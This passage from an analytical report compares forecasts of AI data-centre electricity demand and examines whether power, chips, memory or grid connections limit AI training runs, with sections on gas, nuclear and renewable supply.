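These mix-ups occur in careful publications too. EPRI's 2025 paper lists Berkeley Lab's forecast for 2028 as 45–90 GW of installed capacity in one column and 74–132 GW in the next. The second range assumes 50% utilisation of the connection, so the average load would be 37–66 GW, a third range for the same forecast. Percentages can mislead in the same way. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University projected that by 2027 GPUs would account for 1.7% of US electric capacity, or 4% of electricity sales. The second share is higher because GPUs run more of the time than many power plants do.

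The IEA forecasts that AI will use 465 TWh worldwide in 2030, an average of 53 GW. EPRI's forecast of over 100 GW is for capacity, not average use. Epoch AI also counts capacity, and its estimates from chip sales assume that every chip runs at full power at the same time. If AI data centres use 70% of their capacity on average, as EPRI assumes in its own conversions, the IEA's figure corresponds to 76 GW of capacity, which is much closer to EPRI's forecast.

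Berkeley Lab expects more AI servers in the United States in 2030 than EPRI does, but expects them to run at a lower share of their rated power. The two forecasts can look consistent because Berkeley Lab's servers would draw about 41 GW on average, while EPRI forecasts just over 50 GW of AI capacity. But Berkeley Lab expects its servers to average only 39% of their rated power, so their combined rating would be about 104 GW, twice EPRI's figure even before adding cooling.

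### Extrapolating the supply of chips

Forecasters who extrapolate chip supply start with today's AI capacity and assume it will keep growing at a similar rate. This method needs far less data than Berkeley Lab's, but any error in the starting point or growth rate carries through to the forecast.

In early 2025, RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) estimated that AI data centres worldwide could need 10 GW of additional capacity that year, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, adds that the total for 2025 would be about 21 GW and that the 2030 figure depends on continued exponential growth in chip supply.

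EPRI's 2025 paper compared several growth rates from a starting point of 10 GW worldwide:

| What EPRI extrapolated | Growth per year | World AI capacity in 2030 | US share at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of installed Nvidia chips | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Hyperscalers' investment, at its 2025 growth rate | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Hyperscalers' investment, as forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

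The growth rates in the last two rows apply to annual investment. EPRI estimated that the $371 billion hyperscalers were expected to invest in AI data centres in 2025 could buy around 10 GW of capacity. About half of the money would go on chips, enough for some 5 million B200s, each of which needs close to 2 kW including its share of the power for other equipment. If investment grows by 40% a year, the capacity added each year also grows by 40%.

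RAND's figure of 327 GW for 2030 is more than twice EPRI's highest, mainly because RAND starts from a higher base. EPRI's 10 GW is an estimate for the beginning of 2025, while RAND's 21 GW includes a near doubling during that year. The growth rates are nearly the same, with RAND's at about 73% a year from 2025 to 2030.

Evidence from 2026 supports RAND's short-term forecast. In late November, the sites in Epoch AI's database had 20.4 GW of facility power and an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the rest of that capacity uses the same power per unit of computing, the world total was about 44 GW, or between 26 and 68 GW given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's coverage. RAND's figures for 2025 and 2027 imply about 38 GW at the end of 2026, while EPRI's fastest growth rate implies 29 GW. The lowest of EPRI's four estimates has already proved too low. Bloomberg Intelligence expected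 AI investment to reach $525 billion in 2032, but the largest technology companies are spending around $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres.

RAND's figure for 2030 is much less likely. Growing from 44 GW to 327 GW in four years would require adding about 70 GW a year. The IEA reports that the supply of memory chips limits production to about 25 GW of AI servers a year until the end of 2027. If manufacturers kept that rate until 2030, total capacity would reach roughly 150 GW. They will probably expand, but they would have to nearly triple their output immediately to match RAND's forecast. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that AI data centres worldwide could need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, which is much closer to what suppliers seem able to provide.

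### Requests for grid connections

Developers must apply to a utility to connect a data centre, so utilities have their own evidence of future demand. These applications show where developers hope to build, which national models can't show. However, they are the least reliable of the three methods for forecasting total demand.

In December 2024, large customers had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to connect 63 GW, and about three-quarters of the requests were for data centres. The queue had grown to 130 GW four months later and to over 230 GW by January 2026, while the record demand on the Texas grid is 85 GW. If data centres still made up three-quarters of the queue, their share was more than 170 GW. That is more than the 148 GW of connections that Berkeley Lab forecasts all American data centres will need in 2030.

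Many of the data centres for which developers request power will never be built. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), a study funded by Nvidia, explains that developers consider sites in several states and ask several utilities about prices and incentives before choosing one. Each utility may then include the same data centre in its forecast. Removing the duplicates would require a regional or national register, and Koomey and colleagues found no public one. Other requests are speculative, made by developers who have neither a tenant nor the money to build. Developers who do build may request more power than they will use, and may take years to fill their buildings with servers.

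In Alberta, Canada, developers requested grid connections totalling 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand. In response, the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW. Other operators now ask for larger deposits, set deadlines or connect ready projects first. Utilities have begun to assign probabilities to projects at different stages. These reforms should make the queues more informative, but they also make older and newer figures hard to compare, because a queue may shrink when the rules change even if demand for data centres does not.

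EPRI's 2026 forecast puts US data-centre electricity use at 383 to 793 TWh in 2030. According to Mytton, it starts from existing and announced data centres and applies assumptions about how many will be completed and how heavily they will be used. Mytton calls an announcement "a claim on power" and considers the forecast more useful for finding where the grid will come under strain than for estimating consumption. The range includes both Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh and the IEA's 426 TWh, so it doesn't show which is closer.

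The next table shows the main forecasts for 2030 as average load. Forecasts of AI capacity are converted on the assumption that data centres use 70% of their capacity on average.

| Forecast for 2030 | Published figure | Average load |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, all US data centres | 649 TWh (521–843) | 74 GW (59–96) |
| EPRI 2026, all US data centres | 383–793 TWh | 44–91 GW |
| IEA, all US data centres | 426 TWh | 49 GW |
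| EPRI 2025, US AI only | just over 50 GW | about 35 GW |
| IEA, all data centres worldwide | 950 TWh | 108 GW |
| IEA, AI-focused data centres worldwide | 465 TWh | 53 GW |
| EPRI 2025, AI worldwide | over 100 GW | about 70 GW |
| RAND, AI worldwide | up to 327 GW | about 229 GW |

RAND's forecast remains far above the others after the conversion. The load it forecasts for AI alone is more than twice what the IEA forecasts for all data centres. The other forecasts differ by less than a factor of two when they cover the same region and type of data centre.

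Forecasts that are too high can lead utilities to build unneeded plants and lines that customers must pay for, while forecasts that are too low increase the risk of blackouts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

### Earlier forecasts and the evidence available now

Forecasters have greatly overestimated the electricity use of computers before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes that the internet already used 8% of US electricity, and that the digital economy could use half of the grid's output within a decade. Jonathan Koomey, then at Berkeley Lab, and his colleagues found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. In 2018, data centres used 1.9% of US electricity.

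The forecast had some basis, since data centres' electricity use rose quickly until 2005. Koomey and colleagues argue that the industry paid little attention to efficiency during that boom and focused on it afterwards, which slowed the growth. They expected AI companies to follow the same pattern and pointed to DeepSeek's cheaper models as an early sign.

Utilities have also tended to forecast too much growth. Koomey and colleagues compared forecasts with actual generation for 14 utilities and grid operators that supply about three-quarters of American electricity. From 2009 to 2023 the forecasts were typically too high. In 2023 these companies projected growth of 26% over ten years, far more than they had before, and Georgia Power projected 75%.

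This record is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations, but the savings that kept consumption flat in the 2010s will be hard to repeat. Much of the saving came from moving to efficient cloud data centres, which Mytton points out AI developers already use. Further savings must come mainly from better chips and software, and so far developers have used those gains to do more computing.

Forecasters can also observe more than they could in 2000. Huber and Mills extrapolated from a disputed estimate of use at the time, whereas analysts can now follow chip orders, companies' spending plans and construction. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) counted 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of such sites more than tripled in the 18 months before April 2026. Growth on this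 scale is already happening, and developers who have spent billions of dollars on chips have a strong reason to use them.

However, orders and construction provide evidence for only a few years ahead. Smith and colleagues note that customers place orders six months to two years in advance, and large sites typically take one to four years to build. The forecast of 464 TWh in 2028 therefore has much firmer support than the forecast of 649 TWh in 2030. For 2030, the researchers had to rely on IDC's expectations about chips that nobody had ordered, and they extended the trend in server shipments by a year because IDC's figures stopped at 2029. Those expectations change quickly. Between the 2024 report and the update, IDC cut its forecast of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half but raised its forecast of spending on them. It now expects companies to buy fewer, more powerful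 chips.

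## Whether electricity limits the size of training runs

A country can have enough electricity for all its data centres but no single place that can supply several gigawatts to one training run. Epoch AI examined this problem in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* in August 2024, when compute for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. It estimated the largest run that would be possible in 2030 under each of four constraints: electric power, chip production, training data and latency (the unavoidable delays within the calculations).

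| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Considering all the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The existing trend led to the same figure. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by roughly 4,000. Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest constraint, followed by chips.

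### Chips, data and latency

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get about a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need around 100 million H100-equivalents. The two limits on production in 2024 were advanced packaging, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins processors to their memory, and the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30–100% a year. Sales have since exceeded the pace that the 2030 run required. If the total sold keeps growing at least 2.5-fold a year from about 20 million at the end of 2025, it will pass 100 million during 2027.

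The data limit follows from a rule of thumb that developers get the most from their compute with about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. The web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters. By the usual formula, training it would take:

6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion = 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP

Images and video might triple the supply of data, which would allow a run about ten times as big because a larger dataset also justifies a larger model. Developers can also use models to write new training text, which Epoch AI thought might double the compute a run needs. The data supply was the most uncertain of the four constraints.

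Latency also limits training runs, but only at larger sizes. A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of data. The calculation for each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order and then back again, however many chips are used. In a very large cluster this takes around 400 microseconds per layer. Larger batches reduce the number of adjustments needed, but beyond a certain size, extra data in a batch hardly improves the adjustment. Even so, a nine-month run could reach at least 3 × 10^30 FLOP, 15 times the size Epoch AI forecast.

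### Power at one site and across the country

To estimate the power for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, Epoch AI started with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. The researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

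27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 GW

They rounded this to 6 GW, within the 4–16 GW range of the later EPRI forecast.

Hardly any location could supply that much. The roughly 300 data centres of Northern Virginia, the largest concentration in the United States, had power connections totalling about 5 GW. The largest American power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be hard. Epoch AI therefore put the limit for a single campus at 1 to 5 GW.

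To estimate how much power a training run spread over many sites could use, the researchers started with the total capacity of American data centres. They estimated that this was 40 GW in 2024 and could reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew by 15% a year. Other computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the leading company had a third of this and set aside 80% of its share for training, it could train one model with 8 GW. Because growth rates and market shares were uncertain, the researchers gave a range of 2–45 GW.

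Epoch AI's forecast of 30 GW for the United States in 2030 now looks far too low. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the group's site database implies about 44 GW in late November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the American share at almost three-quarters as of May 2025. If that share still holds, the United States already has about 33 GW. The 44 GW estimate is uncertain, but even the bottom of its range implies about 20 GW in the United States. The researchers deliberately assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast, but AI companies have since found power much faster.

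### Training one model at distant sites

The simplest way to divide a run between sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own part of every batch. It then calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter showing how to change it. The sites combine their gradients, update their copies of the model and start the next batch. The amount of data they must exchange depends on the size of the model, not on how much text each site has processed. Other ways of dividing the work, such as splitting a single layer between chips, need far more communication and are usually used within one site.

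Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread across data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect the sites. Together, the data centres would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

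With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the model would need about 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites must exchange their gradients in about a quarter of a second. Light in a fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, so distance adds only 24 milliseconds. At 16 bits per parameter, each link must carry 1.15 petabits (1.15 × 10^15 bits). Sending the gradients therefore takes 0.19 seconds at 6 petabits a second, and the total is just under 0.22 seconds.

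Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a modern transatlantic cable. The whole network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million would pay for laying fibre and the rest for switches, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres and another $150 billion for the servers.

The weakest assumption is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from experiments on much smaller models. DeepSeek's largest batch for V3 had 63 million tokens. If batches had to stay that small, the sites would need to exchange gradients after every 0.27 seconds of computing. Each exchange would still take 0.22 seconds, so the run would last about 80% longer unless the sites could compute and communicate at the same time. More fibre would shorten each exchange but would not remove the 24-millisecond delay.

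Developers can also reduce the traffic between sites. Gradient compression uses fewer bits for each number, and using 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the data to a quarter. Asynchronous training lets sites continue without waiting for one another. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, is easier to divide among sites because each can generate attempts separately. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a future 10 GW run to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data, so its example is unusually demanding.

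Large companies have already used parts of this approach. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between buildings that Epoch AI believes were close together. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a network that would let its Fairwater site in Wisconsin train models together with data centres in other regions. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft had signed fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion, and that Microsoft's and OpenAI's actions suggested they had worked out how to train across sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft and Google as building linked gigawatt-scale data centres, which could divide a 10 GW run into ten parts.

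None of these companies has confirmed training a frontier model over thousands of kilometres. A distributed run has more points of failure, and its owner needs permits in several states. New training methods might also require more communication than the links can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build the largest single sites they can and link distant ones only when they have to.

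### What electricity costs a 1 GW site

Pilz and colleagues considered power the main obstacle to continued growth. The supercomputer they extrapolated for June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, they thought the industry could probably provide the chips and the money, but no existing industrial facility used nearly as much power. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* likewise describes "a severe near-term supply crunch" in American electricity.

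Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that companies able to afford the chips can also afford expensive electricity. A cost model by Epoch AI allows a check. It describes a hyperscaler's data centre with 1 GW of IT power, a PUE of 1.14 and average utilisation of 71%. The site uses:

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 TWh a year

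At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the site's electricity costs about $590 million a year. That is 7% of its total annual cost of $8.5 billion, which includes the cost of servers and buildings spread over their useful lives. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by 7%. Patel gives a similar figure for a single chip in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and doubling the price of power would add 10 cents.

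A company can also build its own supply. Patel puts the cost of an efficient gas plant at $1,500 per kilowatt and quicker alternatives at up to $3,500. The IEA finds that, to be reliable, on-site gas plants need 30–70% more capacity than the data centre's demand. A site drawing 1.14 GW would then need 1.5 to 1.9 GW of generators, costing $2.2 billion to $6.8 billion. That is 6–18% of the roughly $38 billion it costs to build and equip a one-gigawatt data centre.

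Idle chips cost far more than expensive electricity. About $7.6 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost is for equipment, buildings and land, and the owner bears it whether or not the site is running. If everything else were ready and the site waited six months for power, the owner would lose about $3.8 billion, as much as paying double for electricity would add over more than six years. This explains why companies accept inefficient generators that they can install quickly.

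A shortage of turbines or transformers can delay AI companies as a group even when power is a small part of their costs. They can all afford to bid high, and while a higher bid can move one buyer up the queue, it doesn't increase the number that factories deliver that year. Power may also become a larger share of those costs. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the cost of powering a training run to rise from about 20% of the cost of the chips to 40% by 2030, because computing per dollar was improving faster than computing per watt.

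### Shortages of equipment and memory

In April 2026 the IEA found that grid connections, gas turbines and high-bandwidth memory were all scarce. Turbine orders had risen by 70% in 2025. The IEA also warned that denser server racks would put pressure on the supply of transformers and power electronics.

Turbine manufacturers are expanding production. GE Vernova plans to build 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens plans to increase production from 22 GW to more than 30 GW a year over a similar period. Epoch AI calculates that these two companies alone could produce over 200 GW by 2030, about twice what American AI data centres might need. But both sell most of their equipment outside the United States, and GE Vernova's backlog extended into 2028 when Epoch AI made the calculation.

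A finished power plant may still have to wait to connect to the grid. Works in Progress argues that the United States is short of grid connections more than energy. Grid operators must study how each new plant or data centre would change the flow of power, and the median wait for a new plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. In 2024, a new transformer could take two years to arrive and a transmission line could take ten years to complete.

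Some capacity is available without new plants, because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks. One study cited by Epoch AI found that the grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual use by 0.25%, with the cuts made during those peaks. Epoch AI concludes that power problems will delay projects by months, not years. Most of the largest sites have since reached 1 GW several months later than expected, which supports this conclusion for sites of that size.

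Construction workers may also be scarce. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, and at that rate, building 100 GW at once would take roughly 400,000. Patel calls labour a very large constraint but expects companies to reduce it by assembling whole sections of data centres in factories.

The memory shortage began in late 2025, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Chip production is slow to expand because a new factory takes two to three years to build. By comparison, Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more chips for 2026, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more. Chipmakers can no longer meet demand by diverting capacity from phones and PCs, since Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and the leading memory manufacturer.

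Patel expects the tightest limit at the end of the decade to be the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, at about 70 a year, and Patel doubts it can make many more than 100 a year by 2030. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, together with their memory, requires about two million exposures of silicon wafers. A machine can expose 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so the number of machines needed for a year is:

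2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760) = 3.4

The roughly 700 machines that Patel expects to be in use by 2030 could therefore make chips for about 200 GW of data centres a year, if they made nothing else. This is many times current production, so ASML's output would limit AI only if demand kept growing very fast.

### The United States and China

In November 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, predicted that China would win the AI race, citing its ability to build power capacity. According to Anthropic, which was asking the US government to speed up permits, China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added several dozen gigawatts.

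The long period without growth in American electricity supply makes the country look less able to add power than it is. After inflation, American electricity prices have barely changed in twenty years, which suggests that utilities built little because customers needed little more. Epoch AI argues that the United States has many options for adding power that it has not yet had to try. China still has a lead, since its companies already have the factories, workers and recent experience to build quickly.

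China has enough electricity for AI but is short of chips. Huawei's Horinger campus needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing, but China could easily supply the difference. If its 400 GW of new capacity could reliably provide only a fifth of its rated output, the share that Epoch AI counts for solar power, that would be 80 GW. Even at Horinger's efficiency, and with 40% added for cooling and losses, 80 GW could run about 27 million H100-equivalents, more than manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

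Other customers will use most of that electricity, but the calculation shows that China is far from running out of power for AI. According to the newsletter ruima, American companies lack electricity, while Chinese companies have trouble turning it into computing. Epoch AI judges that China would trail the United States in compute even with unlimited power, because it has fewer and weaker chips. Patel thinks China may have some extreme-ultraviolet machines of its own by the end of the decade, which would ease the chip shortage only slowly.

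### Which constraint has held companies back

Idle chips or buildings are the clearest evidence of whether power or chips are in short supply. A power shortage leaves chips unused until there are buildings with electricity to run them, while a chip shortage leaves finished buildings without servers. Prices are also evidence, because buyers bid up whatever is scarcest.

The main constraint appears to have changed at least twice. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC could not package enough chips. By late 2025, the constraint was power. Satya Nadella said Microsoft was short of power rather than GPUs, and that its chips would sit unused without finished, connected buildings. Memory then became scarce, and in March 2026 Patel said chips were again the biggest bottleneck. Memory makers had raised prices sharply, and he expected prices to double or triple again.

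The market for old chips also suggests a chip shortage. Some AI companies were renting H100s for up to $2.40 an hour in early 2026, well above their cost. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so an owner short only of power would want to replace its H100s. Rising rents for the old chips imply that buyers couldn't get enough new ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a power shortage would also raise the value of any chip already running. Power was still the limit in some places, where developers were building their own gas plants because they couldn't get a grid connection in time.

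These shortages have limited the industry's total compute more than the size of any single run. At 40% utilisation, all the chips at Colossus 2 in November 2026 could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is ten times Grok 4's training compute and nearly five times what the largest run would use if training compute had grown fourfold a year since August 2024. SpaceXAI shares the site with other companies, and every developer also needs chips to run experiments and serve users. The size of training runs has therefore probably depended more on how much of its compute a developer gives to one model than on whether it could find enough power in one place.

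Power at a single site could limit training runs before 2030. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 40 times the computation Colossus 2 can do in 100 days. Epoch AI estimated that such a run would need 6 GW. The largest site under construction, Fairwater Wisconsin, will draw less than 3 GW, including cooling, when Microsoft finishes it in 2028. A developer that wants to keep its training runs growing on trend will have to link several sites, unless a company soon starts a much larger campus or chips improve faster than expected.

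## How data centres get their electricity

A data centre can draw electricity from the grid, generate it on site or do both. Companies also sign long-term contracts with nuclear plants, wind farms and solar farms, but most of that electricity travels over the grid, so the buyer still needs a connection. By Epoch AI's cost figures, the owner of a finished 1 GW site loses about $21 million for each day it has no power. Developers therefore tend to take whichever source they can get first, even if another would be cheaper.

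### Connecting to the grid

To get a grid connection, a developer asks the local utility for a certain amount of power at a particular place and date. The utility usually has to involve the regional grid operator, which manages the high-voltage lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) order *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the procedure at PJM, the operator for 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. A utility can add the data centre to the load it already serves and notify PJM, or it can request new transmission service on the data centre's behalf, which may lead to a system impact study of up to three phases.

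In such a study, engineers model the grid in its most stressed hours, such as a very hot afternoon when a major line has failed, and add the data centre at full power. If a line or transformer would overload, the utility must strengthen it before it can guarantee the supply.

These upgrades can take years. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, reports that some utilities quoted large customers delays of seven to ten years. By June 2024, new transformers took two to five years to arrive, up from less than one year in 2020, and cost 80% more. High-voltage circuit breakers, which cut off the current when something fails, took almost three years.

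The upgrades are expensive for a utility but cost far less than the data centres they serve. Buckeye, an electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of new demand around northern Virginia, mostly from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or about 3% of the cost of building and equipping a 1 GW site. Utilities and their customers dispute who should pay.

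Speculative and duplicate requests slow the studies down, because engineers must examine projects that nobody will build. The studies also depend on one another, so if a large project drops out, later ones may need different upgrades and the engineers have to repeat part of their work. Deposits are supposed to discourage weak applications, but they can be very small compared with the cost of a project. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 fee and asks for deposits of up to $325,000, so a developer hoping to build a $38 billion site can easily afford several applications.

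"Queue" also means different things in different regions. The Texas operator, ERCOT, keeps a queue of large customers waiting to connect. PJM has a queue for power plants but none for new loads (PJM, 2026), and relies on utilities to report the large customers they expect. Twelve utilities presented their figures in September 2026, and PJM began checking how many of the projects were likely to go ahead.

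Even a completed connection is of limited use if the region has too few power plants. PJM forecast in 2025 that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW. New plants must go through their own studies and can fail there too. In August 2026 PJM removed a 750 MW project by the reactor company Oklo from its study process because Oklo had not corrected all the deficiencies in its application. FERC rejected Oklo's complaint in September, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*.

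### Generating power from gas on site

xAI avoided most of this wait at Colossus 1. It moved into an empty factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines on trailers, so the data centre could open in 122 days despite its small grid connection. Mobile turbines are quick to install because they arrive assembled and need little construction, but they are less efficient than a large permanent plant.

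The turbines led to a dispute over air permits. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment that stays in one place for less than a year. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines, whose combined capacity it estimated at 421 MW. The group argued that a power plant of this size needed a permit from the start, and residents objected to the pollution. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines totalling 247 MW. By then, xAI had trained models at the site for months. A developer that copied this approach would risk a lawsuit or an order to shut down its only large source of power.

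On-site plants need 30–70% extra capacity, partly because generators break down and require maintenance. For example, a site that needs 100 MW could run on five 20 MW turbines if they always worked. In practice it needs a sixth to cover maintenance and a seventh in case another breaks down, so its capacity is 40% above demand. On the grid, hundreds of plants share this spare capacity, so each customer needs less of it. AI clusters add to the problem because their chips change their power draw faster than turbines can change their output.

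Turbine orders surged in 2025 partly because overall electricity demand was growing, so AI developers must compete with many other buyers. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster than a grid connection for the industry as a whole. xAI found enough turbines for one site in 2024, but if dozens of developers want them at once, most will have to wait.

Kauf puts the planned on-site gas projects for American data centres at 47 GW. The IEA's satellite images show land clearing or construction at about a fifth of the projects, or roughly 9 GW if those are of average size. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, so much of the 47 GW will probably be built after 2030 or not at all. If the forecast is for generator capacity, the generators could meet only 9–21 GW of demand, because sites install spare capacity. That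 would be about 12–27% of the AI data-centre capacity implied by the IEA's forecast for 2030.

Most developers would still prefer to use the grid, according to the IEA. Some use gas while they wait for a connection. Norris and colleagues describe a service from Enchanted Rock that powers a site with generators until the utility can connect it, then keeps them as backup. The developer can start early without relying on a single plant for decades, but the owner must pay for both the generators and the connection.

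### Nuclear power after the 2024 deals

The nuclear deals of 2024 involved a closed reactor, a working plant and reactors not yet built. Microsoft's contract with Constellation is for the closed one, an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island. Constellation shut it in 2019 because it was losing money. The company expected to spend $1.6 billion on the restart, or about $1,900 per kilowatt, which is well within the range for new gas plants. In 2025 it moved its target date for the restart from 2028 to 2027, and the US government lent it $1 billion. The reactor will supply the grid, and Microsoft will buy its output to match the electricity its data centres use in the region. Other companies can't easily copy the deal, because few closed American reactors are intact enough to restart.

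In March 2024 Amazon bought a data-centre campus beside Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where it planned to take up to 960 MW directly from the plant instead of through the grid. This arrangement, known as co-location, seemed to offer a large supply without a wait for new lines. The plant's existing agreement allowed only 300 MW for the campus, and in November 2024 FERC voted two to one against an amendment that would have raised this to 480 MW. The majority found that PJM had not justified the special terms it proposed. Other utilities had argued that Amazon would benefit from the grid without paying its share of the cost.

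In June 2025 Talen and Amazon replaced the plan with a contract for up to 1,920 MW until 2042, delivered over the grid. Amazon doubled the amount of nuclear power it could buy but gave up the direct connection. The contract adds no generating capacity. Susquehanna was already supplying other customers, so the region must find replacement power as Amazon's use grows.

In December 2025 FERC ruled that PJM lacked clear terms for co-location and ordered it to offer three new services to customers beside power plants. One provides interruptible power while the utility completes upgrades. The other two let a customer reserve a limited amount of grid power, either guaranteed or interruptible, and get the rest from the neighbouring plant. An existing plant cannot withdraw capacity from the grid until the necessary upgrades are in service, and its owner must pay for them, according to JD Supra's *FERC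 Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. A data centre that co-locates with an existing plant may therefore wait about as long for transmission work as one with an ordinary connection. In June 2026 FERC settled some of the terms, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that none of the services was final.

Google's agreement with Kairos Power depends on a new type of reactor. In August 2025 the companies chose a 50 MW plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as the first under the agreement. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, will buy the plant's electricity for the grid that supplies Google's data centres in the area. Kairos plans to start the plant in 2030, and the other 450 MW of the original 500 MW is due by 2035.

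The Three Mile Island restart and the first Kairos plant would together add 885 MW by 2030, less than the 1,246 MW that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 could already draw in November 2026. Plans for later reactors are much larger. Data-centre operators' conditional agreements to buy power from small reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW by April 2026, according to the IEA. These agreements help developers raise money, but they commit the buyer only if the project meets conditions it has yet to meet, so they are weak evidence of how much nuclear power data centres will have in 2030.

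### Renewable power and batteries

Technology companies buy far more renewable electricity than any other group of corporate customers. They signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for it in 2025, according to Modern Power Systems. Under a typical power purchase agreement, a company promises to buy a wind or solar farm's output for many years at an agreed price. The developer can borrow against the promised income to build the farm, which may be hundreds of kilometres from the data centre.

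Such a contract can add clean electricity to the grid, but it doesn't supply the data centre hour by hour. A site that draws 100 MW continuously would need 500 MW of solar panels to match its yearly use, if the panels average a fifth of their rated output. They could produce several times what the site uses at midday, but would produce nothing at night. The company could truthfully report that it bought as much solar electricity as it used, even though other power plants supplied its data centre every night.

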